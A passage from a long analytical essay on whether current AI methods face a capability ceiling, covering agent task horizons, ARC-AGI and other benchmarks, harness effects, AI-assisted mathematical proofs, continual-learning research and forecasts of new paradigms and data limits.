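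Naam now makes a different criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a three- or fourfold difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

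OpenAI's results also allow a rough test of compounding, because its second group of tasks is twice as long as its first. If the failure rate were constant, October's 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would fall to 21% on the longer ones, but agents managed 35%. A constant failure rate would also mean that agents with 46% success on tasks of about three hours reach 80% on tasks of around 50 minutes. Naam puts the task length for 80% success at 16 minutes, even after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and less often on long ones.

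This pattern would appear if agents handled some kinds of tasks well and others badly. OpenAI's figures fit that explanation, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the company's agents also leave mistakes in work that looks finished, which people then have to find and correct. For these agents, the kind of work and the chance of noticing a mistake seem to matter more than the number of steps.

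## Tests said to mark a threshold, and how systems have done on them

When agents do some kinds of work well and others badly, the failures could reflect a cognitive threshold or only a lack of suitable training. One way to find out is to name a line in advance and see whether any system crosses it. Carlini proposed this exercise in March 2025 and listed four lines for readers who had none of their own. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could supply simple problems that people find trivial and no model would soon solve. He put the chance that models would soon solve such problems at about 70%.

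### Carlini's four lines

| Proposed line | Carlini's view in March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't generalise from a little data, so they can't learn a new game from its rules | Already partly wrong | Leading systems work out unfamiliar games without written rules |
| Models can't do better than their training data | Already partly wrong | Models have done so in chess and mathematics |
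| Models can't reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead | Already partly wrong | The limit applies to a single pass, and a chain of thought gets round it |
| Models can't produce new knowledge | Possibly a real barrier, but hard to define | Systems have helped to prove open conjectures, and people dispute what that shows |

Research on chess contradicts the second line. Carlini cites language models that learned only from games between weak players and played better than any of them. This can happen when the players make different mistakes. If each player finds the best move 60% of the time and their errors are scattered, the best move is the most common one in the data, and a model that always picks the most common move will beat them all. RL goes further because it needs no human examples to copy.

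The first threshold combines the ability to work out a new game during a single session with the ability to keep what was learned for the next. The tests below measure only the former. Carlini points out that "new" knowledge usually means old ideas applied to a different problem, which makes it hard to say what would count as crossing that threshold.

### Chollet's unfamiliar puzzles

The best-known tests of Carlini's first line come from François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, according to *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview by ARC Prize, which runs his tests. By this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence if the system has practised on thousands of similar problems. Chollet therefore wanted puzzles that need almost no knowledge and that each follow a different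 rule.

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One rule might make objects fall as if under gravity, while another removes everything except the largest shape. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although developers had increased pre-training enormously between the two. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which was trained with RL to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and it scored 87.5% when given about 172 times the compute.

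Chollet had designed the test as the simplest possible check for fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Willison (2025) quotes his view that a pass shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that require combining several concepts in new ways. The Decoder reported early scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and 1–2% for o3. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public competition that year drew 1,455 teams, the best of which scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

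In the abstract for a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet claims that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." The scores are compatible with that. GPT-4.5, among the largest pre-trained models of its day, solved nothing on ARC-AGI-2, and the systems that later passed also used RL and long chains of thought. Chollet may therefore be right about pre-training alone, but his argument doesn't extend to the methods companies now use.

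ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach that goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with human players. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* treated as a sign of how much AI struggles with fluid intelligence. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions.

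Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that systems would need far more actions than people, even in games they solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this guess was wrong. In a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is close to what Carlini asked for, since the testers had named a dividing line beforehand and said publicly when a system crossed it. Chollet wrote in February 2026 that developers could saturate the test in about a year if they targeted it directly.

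### Two exams for experts

Two other well-known tests measure expert knowledge and reasoning. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred academic subjects and have short answers that software can mark. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, has about 50 problems that professional mathematicians wrote to resemble research.

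| Test | Ability its makers wanted to isolate | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Inferring a new rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Combining several rules | 1–2% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Exploring, inferring goals and planning | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
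| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert reasoning across academic subjects | About 9% (o1, January 2025) | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected version (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The later figure for Humanity's Last Exam is a year old, and newer models probably score higher. Scores at its launch were low partly because its developers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Any exam built this way starts with very low scores, whether or not its questions share a deeper property.

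Both exams also contained many mistakes. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research, while the exam's own team put the figure at about 18%. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Errors in an answer key can make systems seem to have reached a ceiling. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a candidate who answers every question correctly scores about 90%, and one who scores 97% has probably seen the official answers.

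Developers can also raise a score by training on the test's questions or on close imitations. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to a large part of it, although Epoch AI holds some problems back. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders have only the company's word that it didn't. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra, after scoring 97.6%, solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

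### One model with two scores

A test of a model also tests its harness, the software that passes questions to the model and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories.

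| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same harness. This is still a very large improvement, and the harness can't explain it.

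OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

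Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. ARC Prize is testing what a model can do with a minimal interface, which it thinks should be enough for a future AGI. But a search for a ceiling on the current paradigm should use the harness that gets the best performance from the model, provided it contains no hints about the games. Part of the apparent lack of ability in July came from the model losing its reasoning after every move, which would also make a person do badly. Developers could let it keep that reasoning with two settings.

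People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but any one person doesn't necessarily solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% was therefore closer to ordinary human performance than it looks when compared with 100%.

Cost matters too, since Chollet defines intelligence by efficiency. Astra needed less experience of each game than people do, but its best run cost much more. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the $18,817 for that run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

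### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof of a ceiling on reasoning models. The paper tested models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which *n* disks take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing in which pairs of people share a small boat and some combinations are forbidden.

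Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on moderately difficult puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the reasoning models approached that size, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had not reached their token limit. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the full method for solving it.

The best-known reply came from Alex Lawsen, a researcher who credited an AI model as co-author and later acknowledged that his comment contained errors. He showed that some of the river crossings had no solution, because no more than five pairs can get across with a boat that holds three. The tests included six pairs or more and counted every failure against the model. He also noted that the models had to print every move. A 15-disk tower takes 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move,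 and the models were limited to 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, several models wrote a correct one.

These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not all the others. A Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which was well within the limit, and the models still failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs that takes only 11. It may have seen many more Tower of Hanoi solutions in training. If so, the failure shows a weakness in reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which the token limit doesn't explain.

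The study found a limit on what about three models from early 2025 could do alone in a single answer. It gave no reason why later models or whole systems should have the same limit. Later that year, the system that chose each move by vote solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error.

### Proofs of open problems

Unsolved mathematics problems test Carlini's fourth line better than any exam, because they have no existing answer for a developer to leak. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof shows the equations can sometimes "blow up",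 meaning that some quantity in them becomes infinite.

About 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours, according to The Week's *Proof*. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, said it copied unpublished work they had done with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI denied this. If the system did borrow the central idea, it produced less new knowledge than the announcement implied. Howlett also writes, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

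OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports, and has suggested that its models may have found two separate proofs.

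On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. Later that month it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. If the disproof holds, it is a reason for caution about several of the proposed limits on AI, which rely on other conjectures that most specialists accept. OpenAI also says its model proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. That claim adds little evidence for now, because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it.

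The best-verified result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, now at Anthropic, developed the proof with the company's Claude model and released it on 20 November. It is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. They also confirmed that the code states the right theorem, which a proof checker can't do by itself.

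International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. That would make it hard to show that Claude only recombined known ideas, and a great deal of human mathematics also fits that description. If "new knowledge" means a true and important statement that nobody could prove before, the evidence that AI systems can help produce it is now very strong.

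### How often it works, and where

In its FrontierMath Erdős runs, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed budget and a fixed list of 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model solved two, or 3%. This gives a better idea of the success rate than famous successes do, because it includes the failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra was far from solving open problems routinely, though a larger budget or a later model might raise the success rate.

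Results are weaker where no software can check the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished studies by AI researchers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who ran those studies rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. These are only two cases, and both models are older than the ones that produced the autumn's proofs. The contrast with mathematics is still suggestive. Lean can reject thousands of an agent's bad attempts at a proof, but an agent doing open-ended research has to judge for itself whether an experiment answers the question.

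### What repeated crossings are worth

Someone who doubts that a threshold exists can point out that systems have passed one supposed barrier after another, often within a year or two. Suppose a system has a 25% chance of passing each test if there is a threshold, and a 75% chance if there isn't. Each pass then triples the odds that there is no threshold, and five independent passes would multiply them by 243.

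But the passes are not independent. Software can score the results of all five tests in the earlier table, so RL on checkable tasks, followed by long reasoning, could plausibly raise scores on all of them. The passes are much weaker evidence about work that software can't score. They are still strong evidence against the claim that current methods would never solve unfamiliar grid puzzles or prove an open conjecture.

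Defenders of a threshold answer that each test was a poor proxy for the ability they had in mind. Some of the evidence supports them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC puzzles for about four hours on one chip. Nobody would call it generally intelligent, and it scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a program that contains no neural network. Success on one test also carries over poorly to the next. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though a better harness might narrow the gap.

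ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the results. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure deep learning, takes a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

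Marcus also feels vindicated, because Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games, recording where objects were and which actions would move them. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models. But Astra wrote its descriptions as text, and no programmer had to build in a separate symbolic component. If AI does need symbolic models, a network trained by current methods can at least sometimes make its own. Marcus writes that the key question is how reliably it does so.

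The poor-proxy argument is reasonable after one or two crossings, but not after every one. The version that best fits the evidence is that current methods will fall short wherever nobody can check the results automatically, which is a narrower claim than most of the original ones. A critic could test this by adapting Kirgis and colleagues' design. Agents would receive the questions behind a few dozen unpublished studies, and the researchers who ran those studies would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. The critic would say beforehand what acceptance rate would count as a crossing.

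## Learning from few examples and learning after training

An AI agent that works out an unfamiliar game has to start again in the next session unless somebody saves its notes. A child usually remembers the game, and needed far less data to become able to learn it. Many critics take such differences as signs that current methods lack something that more compute won't supply. They most often name sample efficiency, continual learning or a world model.

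### Defining and measuring the candidates

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Researchers can measure it by fixing a score and counting the examples, words or hours of practice each learner needs to reach it. They can also fix the amount of data and compare scores, as the BabyLM competition does by limiting entrants to 100 million words.

Continual learning means gaining new skills and knowledge from experience without losing old ones. It is easy to confuse with memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that in many tests a system receives a ready-made history and then answers questions about it, which measures only whether the system can use a record. A test of learning has to give the system feedback on its own attempts and check whether later attempts improve. It should also retest the old skills to see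 whether the system has kept them.

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. Researchers can test one by checking how well it predicts changes in unfamiliar situations, or whether a robot that plans with it needs fewer real attempts.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

*AI Learning Efficiency*, a critical essay on Wellesley College's computer-science website, estimates that a child could hear at most 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The essay calls this figure ludicrously high and estimates that the true number is 10 to 100 times lower. Llama-3 8B, a small model by current standards, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times the child's maximum.

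The ratio compares learners with very different skills. Unlike a four-year-old, Llama can answer questions about law and chemistry in several languages. A fair comparison would count only the words a model needs to match the child's skills, which is far fewer than 11 trillion. But even an adult who heard words at the same inflated rate for 30 years would have heard fewer than a billion, so a large gap remains.

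The human genome is too small to contain anything like a trained language model, so evolution can't explain the gap by having already done the child's pre-training. The Wellesley essay argues that the genome holds only about 700 megabytes, which must describe the whole body, and that genes don't vary with the language a child will speak. Llama-3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The genome could still contain a very good learning method. In that case, evolution's work is more like inventing the transformer than training it, and critics are right that a much better method exists.

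Children also learn from their other senses. If each eye sends the brain about a megabyte a second, a child receives roughly 130 terabytes of visual data in four years of 12-hour days. Llama's 15 trillion training tokens amount to about 60 terabytes of text. LeCun has used a similar calculation to argue that text contains too little information to learn from alone. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk without much delay, so vision can't explain most of the gap in language learning.

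The comparison also leaves out what a model learns within its context window, the text it can take in at once. A trained model can often use a new word or rule after seeing it once in a prompt. By that measure its sample efficiency is excellent, but it loses what it learned once the context is gone, and it is weak at getting new knowledge into its weights.

### Why developers freeze the weights

After training, developers normally stop changing a model's weights. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages what a network learned before. Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 for the inputs (1, 1). A developer then trains it to answer 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is 0, the second weight doesn't affect the answer, so gradient descent changes only the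 first weight, raising it to 3. The network now answers the new example correctly, but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

Training on both examples together would find weights of 3 and −1, which fit both. So the network had room for both facts and lost one because nothing in the new training preserved it. Developers can mix old data with new, but this gets expensive if a model has to learn something every hour. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding that language models forget more as they get larger, so scale alone may make the problem worse.

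Another reason is that every update would put a released model's test results, safety reviews and outside approvals in doubt, because, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes, they all apply to one exact set of weights. Companies therefore update their models centrally, at intervals of weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). They would have some reason to do so even if forgetting were solved.

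### Experiments that change the weights

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) taught small Qwen3 models 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. In tests, the models had to use the facts as well as repeat them, for instance by deciding whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

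When the team trained each fact as a repeated statement, the model could correctly answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts by the end of training. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Retention depended on how the team taught the later facts. In a separate experiment, the team taught the model one fact and then ten others. The model still gave the original fact in 44–48% of answers if the later training was varied and in 8–9% if it was repetitive, however the team had taught the original.

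The model also forgot less than it appeared to. When it failed every question about a fact after repetitive training, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given to a statement of that fact. The later updates had made the knowledge unusable without erasing it, so a better method might keep it usable.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt to improve its weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question and a worked answer. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes its own response. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Because the teacher is nearly the same model, the student can learn the new material with less change to its general behaviour.

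In one experiment, the team taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after continued pre-training on the source articles. In another experiment, the model learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine in turn, and it kept the earlier skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill once training on the next began.

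Scale helped self-distillation on the chemistry questions. It scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. This counts against the claim that scale cannot help with continual learning, although someone still had to design the training method.

However, people learn far more than three skills in a career, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that some forgetting remains. When O'Neill and colleagues tried similar forms of self-distillation on their stream of 20 facts, the model kept 27–31% of them, compared with 46% after fine-tuning on varied examples. O'Neill's main model had 4 billion parameters, close to the size at which Shenfeld's method had failed to help with chemistry. Nobody has yet shown that Shenfeld's method works over thousands of updates.

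The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more radical experiment from November 2026, in which a 27-billion-parameter model directly edited its own weights after seeing graded answers to practice maths problems. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and no other team had repeated the result.

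### What notes and long contexts can replace

Developers have several ways to make up for frozen weights.

| Substitute | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Immediate use of everything in the current session | Other sessions, and anything that no longer fits |
| Written memory | Facts and lessons that last between sessions | Skills that are hard to put into words |
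| Periodic retraining | Lasting skills that every user shares | Learning from one user's work as it happens |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, compared relying on written memory to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils. Each pupil tries once and leaves after the first mistake, and the next gets only written notes on what went wrong. The comparison is persuasive for playing an instrument, but much office work already depends on documents. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and better use of long contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also describes a weakness in the model Kimi K2.5, which tends to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant.

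A company could collect successful coding sessions and train next month's model on them. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but denies that it is continual learning. An agent that joined a project on Monday would still be relying on its notes by Friday, because its model would not yet have been retrained.

The best direct test of contexts and notes is by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with misleading names and inconsistent price formats. It earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The team runs each system with its history and without it, and calculates

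gain = (*r*ₕ − *r*₀)/(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

where *r*ₕ is the average reward with history, *r*₀ the average without it and *r*ₘₐₓ the maximum. A system that earns 40 points out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with its history has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The subtraction prevents a strong model from looking like a good learner merely because it began with a high score.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and ACE, a dedicated memory system running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% at the highest cost. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. The maximum may be out of anyone's reach, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean people would gain four times as much. The test also covers only tens of problems in a row for most tasks, and Asawa and colleagues didn't evaluate any system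 that updates its weights. Still, the results show that more memory is not enough by itself to make an agent learn well from experience.

### How much would have to change

Some people expect current methods to close the gap. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The public experiments show progress but don't confirm that prediction. However, "satisfying" is too vague to judge the prediction conclusively, and companies may have unpublished methods.

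Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, argue in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people know. They propose agents that instead learn from their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measured results such as exam scores or a user's heart rate. Today's RL also trains models on their own actions, but it mostly uses short, separate tasks and ends before release. It also often gives one score for thousands of tokens. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, lets a learner correct each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final result.

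LeCun would change what the network learns to predict. Driving illustrates his case. Transformer contrasts the 50 supervised hours a young Floridian needs for a licence with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. Those miles don't measure how much training Waymo needed, and the teenager had already spent some 16 years watching things move. LeCun argues that those years produced a world model, which lets the learner imagine a crash without having one. The systems he proposes would also use a world model to simulate actions before taking them.

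So far such planning works mainly for short, specific tasks. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model, which LeCun helped develop, that adapts during planning if the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. World models may also end up supporting current methods. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes Google's Genie 4, which generates simulated environments where robots and software agents can practise.

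Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A rule such as "every parent is older than their child" applies to a new family without further examples, so symbols could help systems learn from fewer examples. Agents that write and run programs already combine the two loosely, so developers may have added part of what Marcus considers missing by giving models a tool for running code.

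Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, predicts the largest change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core which language models lack. As evidence, he cites the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning system. People invented farming and rockets with the same brain design that had evolved on the savannah. He guesses that software with this core could reach human level after training on something like one gaming graphics card, and that it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

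The brain shows that such a method is possible, but language models might still reach the same abilities by a less efficient route. Byrnes believes they never will, though he says he won't argue for that in the essay. The test he names is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. In a separate post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. He tells a commenter that if developers added a loop that kept collecting data and running gradient descent, the learning would come from the loop. He leaves open whether that would work. His argument is therefore about the limits of imitation and doesn't rule out methods like self-distillation.

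Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less specific about what to build. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to "the age of research", now with big computers. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes his complaint that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving the field with more companies than ideas.

Even Altman bet, in March 2026, that somebody would find an architecture as much better than the transformer as the transformer was than the LSTM, an earlier network that read text one token at a time. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI. But a better architecture can exist without being necessary for AGI, and Altman suggested using AI to help find it. Later that year, according to The Decoder's *Sam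 Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". He also said that they seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgment.

### If a new paradigm is necessary, how long might it take?

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander disputed the common inference that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, he used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Transformers were nine years old, so he expected the next advance of that size in about nine years. He dated modern deep learning to 2010, so he expected an advance as large as deep learning in about sixteen. He gave a 25% chance of the first arriving within three years and the second within five.

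One standard version of the rule gives almost the same numbers. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If *t* years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next arrives within *x* years is

*x*/(*t* + *x*)

For an advance on the scale of transformers, the chance that the wait will be at most three years is 3/12, or 25%. For one on the scale of deep learning, the chance that it will be at most five years is 5/21, or 24%. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years for the smaller advance and 48 years for the larger.

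Alexander's list of milestones includes a long wait, with nothing between the multi-layer network of 1967 and 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1985, but would have waited 34 years for the next one on the list. Under the rule, a wait at least that long has a 21% chance, so this history doesn't refute it. But the result depends on which advances Alexander counts as landmarks.

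He also argues that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances about constant. If so, the chance of a new advance doesn't depend on how long ago the last one came. His list has three gaps between the 1950s and the transformer, averaging about 20 years. At that rate, the chance of another advance is 14% within three years and 22% within five. These figures are lower than his but still too high to ignore. Alexander thinks advances will come sooner than even Lindy's law implies, because the field is growing and AI systems are joining the research.

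A more serious problem is that the rule predicts an advance of a certain size, while the critics say AGI needs a particular kind of advance. The next breakthrough might improve vision or cut costs without solving continual learning. If it had a 50% chance of supplying the missing ingredient, Alexander's 25% would fall to about 12%, and it would fall further if AGI needed several ingredients.

Alexander also remarks that three to five years, his 25% estimate, is about as long as people who expect language models to suffice typically think AGI will take. His even-odds estimates, which are a better comparison with their typical forecast, are nine and sixteen years, so needing a new paradigm would still mean a substantial delay. Developing the idea could add more time. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, though Alexander attributes most of that interval to building up compute, which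 companies now have.

Alexander argues well against dismissing AGI as a distant worry. Some who think current models lack essential abilities agree with him, including Patel, who in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) expected AGI within a decade or two. Alexander also claims that if scaling stalls, companies will try the ideas they already have, and progress will resume after a few months of confusion. RL for long reasoning arrived in roughly this way in 2024, but by his own dates, multi-layer networks took 43 years to become modern deep learning.

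## Data, chips, power, money and research effort

Even if current AI methods lack nothing essential, shortages of text, chips, electricity, money or researchers can slow their progress. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, several of these shortages could arrive between 2027 and 2030. Pre-training progress would then slow to a little over half its present pace, assuming recent trends in chips and algorithms continue.

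### How much text is left

The standard estimate of the supply of text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* They put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on good text several times. They expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

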